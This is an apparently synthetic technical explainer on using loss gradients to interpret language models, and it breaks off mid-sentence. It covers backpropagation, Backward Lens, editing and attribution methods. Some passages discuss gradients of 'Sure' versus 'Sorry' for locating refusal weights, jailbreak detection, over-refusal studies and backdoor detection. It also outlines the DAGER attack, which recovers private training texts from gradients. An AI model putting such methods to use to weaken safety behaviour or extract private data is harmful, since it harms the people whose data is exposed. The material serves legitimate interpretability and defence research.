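# Loss gradients as a tool for examining language models: what they learned, which weights carry safety behaviour, and which data taught it

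## Loss, gradients and what they can explain

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training algorithm first computes the model's loss on a passage, a number that is high when the model gave the passage low probability. It then computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one slope for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The algorithm moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on the next passage.

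Gradients are also useful after training. Nobody can tell from billions of raw weights why a model chose one word over another, but gradients can at least rank the weights by how much a small change to each would shift the result. Researchers use gradients to trace an output back to words in the prompt, parts of the network, single weights and training examples. Safety researchers mostly want to know which weights make a model refuse dangerous requests and which training data led it to misbehave.

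### From a text to a loss

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A model can therefore score a text by predicting each token from the ones before it and multiplying the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appear.

The standard score is the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target token, the one that should come next. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The loss for a longer target is the sum of its tokens' losses, though training code usually takes their average.

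Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer to compute the probabilities from the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, and every layer adds two things to that vector. Attention adds a weighted mix of information from this and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block adds the result of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function in between. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses a layer as new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output. The running vector is called the residual stream.

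After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. All the vectors the model computes along the way are called activations. They differ from text to text, while the weights stay fixed.

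### One backward sweep

One way to find a slope is to change one weight slightly, run the model again and compare the losses. This takes a separate run for every weight, so a model with seven billion weights would need seven billion runs.

Backpropagation computes the slopes for every weight and activation in one backward pass. A weight affects the loss only through the values the model computes from it, so its slope is the product of the local slopes along each path from the weight to the loss, summed over all paths. The computer first runs the model forward and stores the intermediate values. It then works backward from the loss, using the slopes at each layer to compute those at the layer before. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) traces the first published description to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. The method became well known among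 neural network researchers in 1986.

Calculating a full gradient also takes little compute. Baydin and colleagues put it at less than six times the compute needed to run the function once, and typically two to three times, however many inputs there are. In a transformer, each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to calculate the slopes for that matrix's weights and one to calculate the slopes passed to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, as How To Scale Your Model shows in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*.

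Memory is the main constraint, because the stored activations add up. In the same guide's example, a model with 64 layers and vectors of length 8,192 would need 84 terabytes to store every activation for a training batch of four million tokens. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt would need about 21 gigabytes. In practice, engineers store only some of the activations and recompute the rest.

### A three-token example

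In the last step of a tiny model with a three-token vocabulary, the final hidden vector is (1, 2) and the unembedding matrix has two rows and three columns, giving six weights. The resulting probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The target is the second token, so the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.609.

The sweep starts at the logits. The loss is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, minus the target's logit. Its slope with respect to each logit is that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule as the starting point for studying gradients. In this example the slopes are (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), so raising the first logit would increase the loss and raising the second would reduce it. The slopes sum to zero because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

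Next come the weights. Each logit is the hidden vector's first entry times one weight plus its second entry times another, so the slope for a weight is the hidden entry it multiplies times the error at the logit it feeds:

- weights on the first hidden entry (1): 0.7, −0.8, 0.1
- weights on the second hidden entry (2): 1.4, −1.6, 0.2

The second row is just twice the first, a regularity (low rank) that makes weight gradients easier to read than their size suggests.

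A training step with learning rate 0.1 changes each weight by −0.1 times its slope. The first-order approximation of the effect on the loss multiplies each slope by the change in its weight and adds up the results. The squared slopes sum to 5.7, so the loss should fall by 0.1 × 5.7 = 0.57. Running the model again with the new weights gives the actual change in loss.

| Token | Probability before | Slope at the logit | Change in logit | Probability after |
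|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.700 | 0.7 | −0.35 | 0.556 |
| Second (target) | 0.200 | −0.8 | +0.40 | 0.336 |
| Third | 0.100 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.107 |

The new loss is −ln 0.336 = 1.089, a fall of 0.52.

### Why the prediction was off

The missing 0.05 comes from curvature, the change in the slopes themselves. As the target's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.336, the slope at its logit flattens from −0.8 to −0.66, so further movement lowers the loss by less than the starting slope predicted. The Hessian describes curvature in full, as a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights. The table has 36 entries for six weights and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for seven billion, so nobody writes it out for a large model.

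*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) expresses the loss after a step as the old loss, minus a slope term proportional to the learning rate, plus a curvature term proportional to the square of the learning rate. In the three-token example, the curvature term is 0.045, and including it brings the predicted fall in loss to 0.525, within 0.005 of the actual fall.

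Because of that square, doubling a step doubles the slope term and quadruples the curvature term. For plain gradient descent, Kalra and colleagues give a rough learning-rate limit of 2 divided by the sharpness, above which the loss goes up. Sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. On large models, they measure something close to sharpness by searching for the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, which takes five or six forward runs. On checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with up to seven billion weights, curvature measured this way kept growing during training. That suggests a first-order prediction can be trusted over a shorter distance late in training than early on.

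The formula can still be wrong after the curvature correction. In the three-token example, it predicts that the loss will end up above its starting value once the learning rate passes about 1.28. The actual loss at that rate is nearly zero, because every step along this gradient raises the target's logit relative to the other two. Slope and curvature describe the loss close to the current weights, and the region where they predict it well can be small.

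A zero gradient is especially easy to misread. At a sharp minimum, moving a weight in either direction may raise the loss a lot. Yet the gradient there is zero, by the definition in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), so a first-order approximation predicts that no weight matters.

### Slopes for inputs, activations and weights

One backward pass computes gradients for everything the loss depends on, and the researcher chooses which to examine. Gradients for the input show which parts of a prompt the loss is sensitive to. Because text is discrete, with no halfway point between "cat" and "dog", these gradients are computed for the tokens' embedding vectors, and the researcher has to reduce each token's gradient vector to a single number.

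Slopes for the activations show where in the network, and in which directions, a change would affect the loss. In the three-token example, the slope for the hidden vector is 0.7 times the first token's column of the unembedding matrix, minus 0.8 times the second's, plus 0.1 times the third's. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) collects such slopes at each layer over many token positions and averages their products to find the directions in activation space that next-token loss depends on most. Weights persist from one prompt to the next, so their slopes are most useful for questions about what training put into them and what further training could remove.

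The usual check on any of these is an ablation: the researcher removes a part of the model, or sets it to zero, and measures what changes. The same method works on a prompt, by deleting one token at a time. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes treat ablation as the ground truth for attribution, but warn that a prompt with missing tokens is unlike normal text. Ablation needs a separate run for every part tested, while a gradient estimates all the results at once. However, setting a part to zero is a large change, and first-order estimates can be inaccurate for large changes, as the three-token example showed.

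Researchers can also use weight gradients to compare two texts. If the model takes a training step on text A, the loss on text B falls by approximately the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). Training on A therefore helps with B when the dot product is positive and hurts when it is negative. Influence scores, which estimate the effect of single training examples, build on this idea. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a more detailed version to study over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, by estimating how training on one prompt shifts the first token of the reply to another. Researchers often divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients and report the result as cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

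*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient of each of 1,000 educational web texts with that of an altered copy, such as a translation into Chinese, French or German, or the same text with every other letter capitalised. In weaker models, the gradients of several kinds of copy were no more similar to the original's than the gradient of an unrelated English text was. In more capable models, the copies and their originals had similar gradients, so gradient similarity in these models reflected meaning as well as surface form.

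Gradient similarity is still not a reliable measure of topic similarity. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts on Llama 2-7B, using the gradients of the small added matrices that LoRA fine-tuning trains, and found that similar input embeddings were a poor guide to similar gradients. The two findings are compatible because a gradient depends on what the model got wrong as well as on what it read, and the model can make quite different errors on two passages about the same subject.

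### "Sure" or "Sorry"

Every loss needs a target, and after training the researcher can choose it. This choice determines what the gradient measures. There are good examples in safety research, but explaining them requires defining a few terms first.

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, often starting with something like "Sorry, I can't". Safety fine-tuning is extra training after the main run, on examples or preferences that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A defence can achieve a low rate but block too many harmless requests. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested an earlier defence, SafeDecoding, on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users. SafeDecoding reduced the attack success rate to 7.38% but blocked 62.89% of the harmless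 prompts.

Suppose the three tokens in the worked example are "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", the possible first words of a reply to a request for bomb-making instructions. The calculation above used "Sure" as the target, so its slopes show which changes to the weights would make the model more likely to comply. With "Sorry" as the target, the loss is only 0.357 and the errors at the logits are (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The prompt and weights are the same, but the two weight gradients point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.90.

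The "Sorry" gradient is also about a third as long as the "Sure" gradient, and it would shrink towards zero if the model became certain to refuse, even if the refusal depended heavily on particular weights. A search for those weights that uses only "Sorry" as the target could miss them in the models that refuse most firmly. The "Sure" gradient stays large in those models. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) paired prompts with "Sure" to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and Chiniya and colleagues later computed both gradients for each prompt.

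A researcher can also examine the choice between two words by subtracting the "Sure" errors from the "Sorry" errors. The result, (−1, 1, 0), is the slope of the gap between the two logits. The third token no longer contributes, and the result no longer shrinks as the model becomes more certain.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, showed what such a contrast adds for ordinary text. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". When gradient methods are used to explain "barking" alone, they tend to highlight the word just before it, "from", which mostly determines its grammatical form. When they are used to explain why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", they highlight "dog", and if the alternative is "walking", they highlight "stop". *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the same idea to errors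 on realistic benchmarks, contrasting the wrong token with a plausible alternative.

The gradient for a one-word target covers only the opening word of a reply. A model can begin with "Sure" and then decline, or refuse without using "Sorry". A longer target would cover more of the reply, but its gradient would combine the slopes for every word the researcher wrote.

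## What the gradient of a weight matrix contains

The gradient of a weight matrix has as many entries as the matrix, often many millions. But for a short prompt, all of these entries come from multiplying a few vectors that the model and backpropagation compute. Researchers can separate these vectors and translate many of them into words.

### Inputs times errors

Suppose a layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to get an output vector z. The weight in row i and column j multiplies x[i] and adds the result to z[j], so increasing that weight changes z[j] by x[i] times the increase. Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of z. These slopes form a vector called the error signal, δ. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is then x[i] × δ[j].

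The full gradient is the outer product of x and δ, a table of every entry of x multiplied by every entry of δ. Every row is a multiple of δ and every column is a multiple of x, which is why the second row of slopes in the three-token example was twice the first.

A longer prompt sends one input vector per token through the same matrix, and each token has its own error signal. The slopes add up:

gradient of W = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + … + xₙᵀδₙ

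The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. One outer product has rank 1, because all its rows are multiples of the same vector. In a sum of n outer products, every row is a weighted sum of the n error signals, so the rank cannot exceed n. It can be lower if some of the vectors are zero or are weighted sums of the others. When a training batch has more tokens than the matrix has rows or columns, this bound is no longer useful, because the matrix's dimensions already limit the rank to less than n.

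For a short prompt, the gradient of a weight matrix can be written with far fewer numbers than the matrix has weights. Each feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 medium has about 4.2 million weights. The prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" is six tokens long in this model, so the whole gradient of one of these matrices can be written as six pairs of vectors, one per token, or about 31,000 numbers.

A gradient preserves its inputs precisely enough that it can leak private text. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model by sending gradients to a server while keeping their texts private. *DAGER* (2024) presents an attack that recovers these texts from the gradients. It computes the embedding of every vocabulary token at every position and checks whether each embedding is a mixture of the columns of a first-layer attention gradient. Tokens from the private text pass this check, while unrelated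 vectors almost never do. Repeating the check at the second layer puts the tokens in order. On GPT-2, Llama 2 and the older model BERT, the attack recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. It requires the total number of tokens to be smaller than the length of the model's vectors, which is the same condition that makes the rank bound informative. *SOMP* (2026) extends this kind of attack to longer texts and larger batches by looking for a small set of candidate sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one.

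### The logit lens

Researchers often use the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, to turn an internal vector into words. They take the residual stream at a middle layer, skip the remaining layers, apply the model's final normalisation and multiply by the unembedding matrix. The tokens with the highest logits are a rough translation of the vector. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) lists later work that applied the same projection to weights and gradients.

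The translation assumes that a middle layer represents words in roughly the same way as the last layer. This assumption holds better in later layers than in early ones, where the top tokens are often gibberish. Researchers can also read too much into a clear translation. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, found that the components where a behaviour is most visible are not necessarily the ones where an intervention works best.

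In 2024, Katz and colleagues applied the logit lens to gradients, a method they called Backward Lens. They studied the feed-forward block, whose first matrix expands the residual vector, typically to four times its length, and whose second matrix shrinks it back. The lens only works on vectors the same length as the residual vector, which are the inputs for the first matrix and the error signals for the second.

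### A target with a minus sign

Backward Lens starts with an edit, for which the researcher picks a prompt and a new answer, computes the loss on that answer alone and runs one backward pass. As before, the slope at each logit is the token's probability, with 1 subtracted if the token is the target. Passing these slopes back through the unembedding matrix gives the first error signal inside the network, which is the sum of the matrix's token vectors, each weighted by its token's slope.

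If the target is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, its vector gets a weight of −0.999, and the vectors of all the other tokens share a total weight of +0.999. The target's vector dominates the sum when that positive weight is spread over many tokens. If the model instead puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token, the error signal is close to that token's vector minus the target's.

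Because of the minus sign, the logit lens ranks "Paris" near the bottom, so the researcher has to read the lowest-ranked tokens instead of the highest. Training subtracts the gradient, which turns the minus into a plus and adds "Paris" to the weights.

The error signal also travels back along the residual stream to earlier layers, and each layer it passes through adds to it. Each feed-forward block therefore receives some version of the "Paris" vector. The derivation leaves out the normalisation layers, which would complicate the formulas.

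### Imprint and shift

The outer-product formula shows what one training step does to the block. Suppose the step uses a single token and a learning rate η, and the block then receives the same input again. In the first matrix, the total input to neuron j changes by

−η × ‖x‖² × δ[j]

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries of x. Each neuron has gained or lost a scaled copy of x, so it now responds more or less strongly to x and to anything similar. Katz and colleagues call this the imprint.

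For the second matrix, x is the activations between the two matrices, and the output changes by −η × ‖x‖² × δ. The squared length is never negative, so this change, the shift, always moves the output directly against the error signal and hence towards the new target. The logits in the three-token example moved in the same way. The input (1, 2) has a squared length of 5 and the learning rate was 0.1, so each logit changed by −0.5 times its slope.

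*Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (2023) had already derived the shift for a single matrix. It also pointed out that fine-tuning usually updates several layers at once, which complicates the result because a later layer no longer receives exactly the same input after the step.

For a different input vector x′, the same formula applies with the dot product of x and x′ in place of the squared length. The update therefore changes the matrix's output in much the same way for any prompt whose internal vectors resemble those of the edited prompt, even if the researcher didn't intend it.

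### From Barcelona to Paris

GPT-2 medium completes "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona". Katz and colleagues computed the gradient for changing the answer to "Paris" and examined the feed-forward block at layer 14. For each token of the prompt, the table lists the top tokens for the first matrix's input, the lowest-ranked tokens for the second matrix's error signal, and the length of that error signal.

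| Prompt token | Input: top tokens | Length of error signal | Error signal: bottom tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | comma, the | 0.029 | Paris, ienne |
| ion | fall, fish, wood | 0.035 | France, é |
| el | Cruz, McC, Esp | 0.067 | Libyan, Libya, France |
| Messi | Jr, Junior, Sr | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain |
| plays | football, golf, alongside | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit |
| for | Team, team, a | 0.165 | Paris, Copenhagen |

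The last row fits the theory well. At "for", the model's internal vector resembles "team", and the step would push the block's output towards "Paris" whenever the block receives such a vector. The "Messi" row has an equally long error signal, but nobody could guess the edit from its tokens.

The other rows matter less because their error signals are shorter. Very short vectors also produce misleading translations, because even a vector of zeros gets a ranking of tokens, with commas and "the" at the top and "VIDIA" and "advertisement" at the bottom. Gradients for the least affected neurons gave these same tokens. Scaling every vector to the same length before projecting it reveals the target more often, but hides how little some vectors contribute.

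Katz and colleagues also projected the gradients of individual neurons in this layer, which has 4,096. The largest gradients were nearly all copies of the error signal at "for", some with the sign reversed. In Llama 2-7B, the same edit showed both halves of the error signal. At the final token in the upper layers, "Barcelona" often ranked first and "Paris" second from the bottom, so the step would weaken "Barcelona" and strengthen "Paris".

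### Results over 100 prompts

The main measurements used Llama 2-7B and several sizes of GPT-2, with 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to factual answers. Outside the last layer, the gradient's rank equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5% of the time. In the last layer the rank was 1, because the loss depended only on the prediction after the final token and no information moves between positions after the last attention step, so every other token had an error signal of zero there.

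At the final token, the error signal ranked the target among the least likely tokens through most layers of every model tested. The pattern weakened in the first few layers, where the logit lens is least reliable. In GPT-2 XL, the largest error signals were on the subject's tokens in the early layers and on the final token around the second quarter of the network. Most others were close to zero.

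The models got about 84% of the CounterFact prompts wrong, usually continuing with a word such as "a" or "the", so most edits, unlike the one from "Barcelona" to "Paris", did not replace one fact with another.

### Editing without a backward pass

If the gradient is mostly the final token's input times the target's vector, a researcher should be able to edit the model by adding that product to its weights, without computing a gradient. Katz and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL. They ran the prompt forward once, recorded the final token's input to the second matrix in layer 35, multiplied it by the target's vector, and added the scaled result to the weights.

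They compared this "forward pass shift" with ordinary fine-tuning and three editing methods on 1,000 CounterFact edits. MEND trains a separate network to turn gradients into edits, while ROME and MEMIT calculate a weight change that inserts the new association. Neighbouring prompts are related prompts whose answers the edit should not change. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

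| Method | Edited prompt correct (%) | Paraphrases correct (%) | Neighbouring prompts correct (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.4 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 199.8 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 95.0 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shift | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 |

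Forward pass shift tied with ROME on the edited prompts but did much worse on paraphrases, and it cut accuracy on neighbouring prompts by almost half, so it is too imprecise for editing. It did well as a test of what the gradient contains, because its three accuracy scores are close to those for fine-tuning the same layer. However, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that changing the answer to a prompt is a weak test of whether a model has learned a fact.

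### Later evidence

The earlier 2024 study left out attention layers. *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) gives the same kind of derivation for them. In each attention head, a table of scores determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The backward pass produces a matching table of gradients, which Katz and Wolf call reversed attention.

One of Katz and Wolf's examples is the prompt "I like Italy and France, I visited the city of", with "Florence" as the target. In the GPT-2 XL head with the largest slopes, a training step would increase attention to "Italy" and reduce it to "France". To test whether these tables of slopes affect behaviour, Katz and Wolf averaged them over training examples and added them to the model's attention without changing the weights. On a task where GPT-2 XL had to give a word's opposite after seeing one example, accuracy rose from 18% to 56%. The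 tasks were short and had a fixed format, so the result is weak evidence about longer text.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, support the idea that feed-forward blocks can work as memories of input–output pairs. They proved that, under a mild condition, such a block can be rewritten exactly as a sum of stored outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. The similarity measure has to correct for overlap between the stored inputs, which a plain sum of outer products does not do. The theorem holds however the block got its weights, so it does not show that training stored the examples one at a time. They also argue against the older view that each neuron stores one fact, because a model that worked that way would store far fewer facts than real models do.

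### Following gradients through training

Backward Lens examines one training step on a finished model. An early experiment tried to interpret every step of a training run. The researchers trained a small three-layer language model on Wikipedia text and saved the weight changes from each training passage, which took up 882 gigabytes. For the weights that changed most, they looked for words that were unusually common in the passages that caused those changes. They then switched off the corresponding neurons to see whether the model's predictions of those words changed.

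One neuron changed sharply on passages containing "war". The model predicted "war" either with or without this neuron in 232 cases, and switching the neuron off changed the prediction in 130 of them, typically to "war". The neuron's activations alone had not shown a link to that word. But the researchers could link only 23 neurons to particular words, about 2% of the feed-forward neurons, and they found nothing usable in the attention heads. Gradients for whole batches were too noisy, so they had to separate them by passage. They estimated that saving the same records for a model the size of GPT-3 would take 490 exabytes.

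Saved optimizer updates can't replace saved gradients. Katz and colleagues used plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers mix in earlier gradients and rescale each weight's step separately, so the update to a matrix may not have the low rank of its gradient.

Xu measured how much this matters in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (April 2026). Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic with remainders, a task where models can suddenly begin to generalise long after memorising the training examples. At intervals during training, Xu nudged the attention weights along a chosen direction and compared the resulting change in the model's features with the change from a nudge in a random direction. The features were the slopes of the correct answer's logit with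 respect to the input embeddings.

When a model was trained on one task, the main directions in AdamW's recent updates affected the model's features at most 3 to 9 times as much as a random direction did, while directions from the gradients reached about 100 to 330 times. Much of that gap is expected, because the gradient and the measure of this effect depend on the same derivatives inside the model. Training one model on four tasks at once was a more informative test. The update directions then had no more effect than random ones, because the four tasks had partly cancelled each other out in the combined update. Gradients computed separately for each task gave directions with 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones.

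These directions showed where features were changing, but the model did not need them to learn. It generalised at about the same point in training when Xu removed them from the gradient. When Xu let the attention weights change along only three directions, the model generalised more than twice as fast, even if the directions were random. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage of gradients over updates holds in large language models.

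### What the next step would write

"Paris" appeared in Messi's gradient because a researcher chose it as the target. The gradient showed where a training step would write "Paris" and which inputs would then trigger it, but it was not evidence that the model already linked Messi to the city. A gradient can also be small when the model has already stored the answer. The gradient for "Barcelona" shrinks towards zero as the model becomes sure of that answer, as does the gradient for "Sorry" when a model is certain to refuse.

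*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) revives a formula from the 1960s that describes what a weight matrix has stored. After plain gradient descent, the matrix equals its starting values plus the sum of every past input–error product, each scaled by minus the learning rate at that step. When the matrix is applied to a new input, each past term contributes its scaled error signal, weighted by the dot product between the old input and the new one. The gradient for a new prompt supplies only the next term in the sum, which the matrix has not yet stored.

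Irie and colleagues used this to trace the outputs of small image classifiers and language models back to training examples. Their method requires saving an input and an error signal for every training token at every layer, which is impractical for a large model. Comparing a model's weights or activations before and after fine-tuning is less demanding. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) does this with the logit lens and the related Jacobian lens to look for hidden backdoors that fine-tuning has already introduced.

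## Attributing an output to the words of the prompt

A weight gradient shows what a training step would change. To find which words of a prompt led the model to an output, researchers instead use the gradient with respect to each token's embedding. An attribution method then reduces each token's gradient to a single score.

### Two quick scores

Let F be the output to explain, such as the logit of the next token. Let x be the embedding of one prompt token, and g the gradient of F with respect to x. The two simplest scores are:

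- saliency = ‖g‖, the length of the gradient vector
- gradient times input = x · g, the dot product of the embedding and its gradient

Saliency is the steepest rate at which F can change when the embedding moves slightly. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the output. The sign of gradient times input does show this, because gradient times input is a first-order estimate of how much F would fall if the embedding were set to zero. The same kind of estimate for activations inside the network is called attribution patching.

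The two scores can disagree. If x = (2, −1) and g = (0.5, 1), saliency is 1.12 but gradient times input is 1 − 1 = 0, because the two products cancel. Some researchers use "gradient times input" to mean the length of the entry-by-entry product instead, which is 1.41 here.

### When the slope is zero

Both scores use the slope at the actual input, so they can be zero for a word that strongly affects the output. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

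This is called saturation. The "Sorry" gradient shrank for a similar reason as the model became certain to refuse.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a solution. The researcher picks a baseline x′ that stands for missing input, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and averages the gradient along the way:

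integrated gradient for entry i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

In the example, the path from 0 to 2 has a slope of 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in f. Software averages the slopes at a limited number of points. With 20 evenly spaced points ending at x = 2, the result is 0.9 or 1.0, depending on which slope the software uses at the corner.

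Integrated gradients, summed over every entry of every token's embedding, equal F(x) − F(x′), the change in output from the baseline. This property, called completeness, means the scores divide up the whole change in output, but it doesn't guarantee that they divide it correctly.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the only method to satisfy a set of reasonable axioms. One axiom requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

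### No blank word

Integrated gradients explain only how the output differs from its value at the baseline. In the example, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 makes the score 0, because f(1) and f(2) are equal.

A black picture is a natural baseline for an image, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a vector of zeros, which is not the embedding of any word. Other candidates are the average embedding and the special tokens for padding, unknown words and masked words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) produced eight versions of integrated gradients by varying only the baseline, the number of steps and whether F was a logit or a probability.

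*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for using the mask token as the baseline, since models such as BERT learn to treat it as a missing word. The padding embedding is untrained and could lie close to a meaningful word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also favours the mask token, because the output at the baseline should be near zero. With a maximum length of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for a baseline of mask tokens and 1.12 for padding.

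That does not help with most chatbots, which were trained to predict the next token, without masks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models have no trained baseline, since they never learned to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) shows how integrated gradients can go wrong with a baseline of zeros. In one prompt, Llama 3.2 describes a person as "liberal", and saliency gives most of the credit to the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients shift the credit to the first few tokens. Near the baseline, where the prompt is almost all zeros, the gradients are large and fall almost entirely on the earliest positions. Liu and colleagues blame the attention sink, language models' tendency to attend heavily to the first tokens regardless of their content. Further along the path, the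 largest gradients were often on words such as "and". Integrated gradients also took about 20 times as much computation as a single gradient.

### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues drop the baseline and go back to slopes at the actual input, but they widen the choice of what to explain. They start from the model's last hidden vector y, just before the unembedding matrix. The Jacobian for a token is the table of slopes of y with respect to that token's embedding. Computing the whole table would take thousands of backward passes, so they pick one direction v in the space of y and compute

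influence of a token = ‖vᵀ × Jacobian‖

for all tokens in one backward pass. On one graphics card, the backward pass for an example prompt took 0.027 seconds, less than the 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. There are three Scopes, each with its own v:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the target token's vector from the unembedding matrix. This is just saliency for the target's logit.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself. Making y longer scales up all the logits together and sharpens the probabilities, so this Scope finds the words that control the model's confidence.
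- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to y would alter the next-token probabilities the most.

Fisher Scope needs a second-order calculation because the KL divergence, the usual measure of distance between two probability distributions, is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed. Its gradient there is also zero, so the first useful term is its curvature. For a softmax, the curvature is exactly Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where W is the unembedding matrix (with one row per token) and p is the list of token probabilities. Fisher Scope's direction is this matrix's leading eigenvector, and finding it takes no extra pass through the network.

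To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded how far the log probability of the correct next token fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion weights and two datasets with 1,000 passages each. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word can be guessed only from the wider context, and IWSLT2017 contains German-to-English translations. The table gives the average fall for three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset (a larger fall is better).

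| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma 3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient times input | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.41 | 1.20 |

The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations. Of the other two, one was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won on Gemma 3 4B translations. Most of the margins are much smaller than the gap between any gradient method and random deletion. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because it uses the best of three Scopes and the best of only two older methods, both chosen on the same passages used to compare them.

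Liu and colleagues criticise integrated gradients for giving the model unfamiliar inputs. Zeroing tokens does the same, so they repeated the test with padding tokens. A Scope method then came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations, but on Gemma 3 1B, all five gradient methods scored within 0.02 of each other.

Fisher and Temperature Scope did well without being given the correct next token, even though that token is what the test measures. This makes them useful for open-ended text, where no single next word is right. However, none of the Scopes solves saturation. In the earlier example, the Jacobian is zero at x = 2, so the influence is zero for any v.

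### Adding curvature, attention and masking

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, do try to solve it. Their score for a token is

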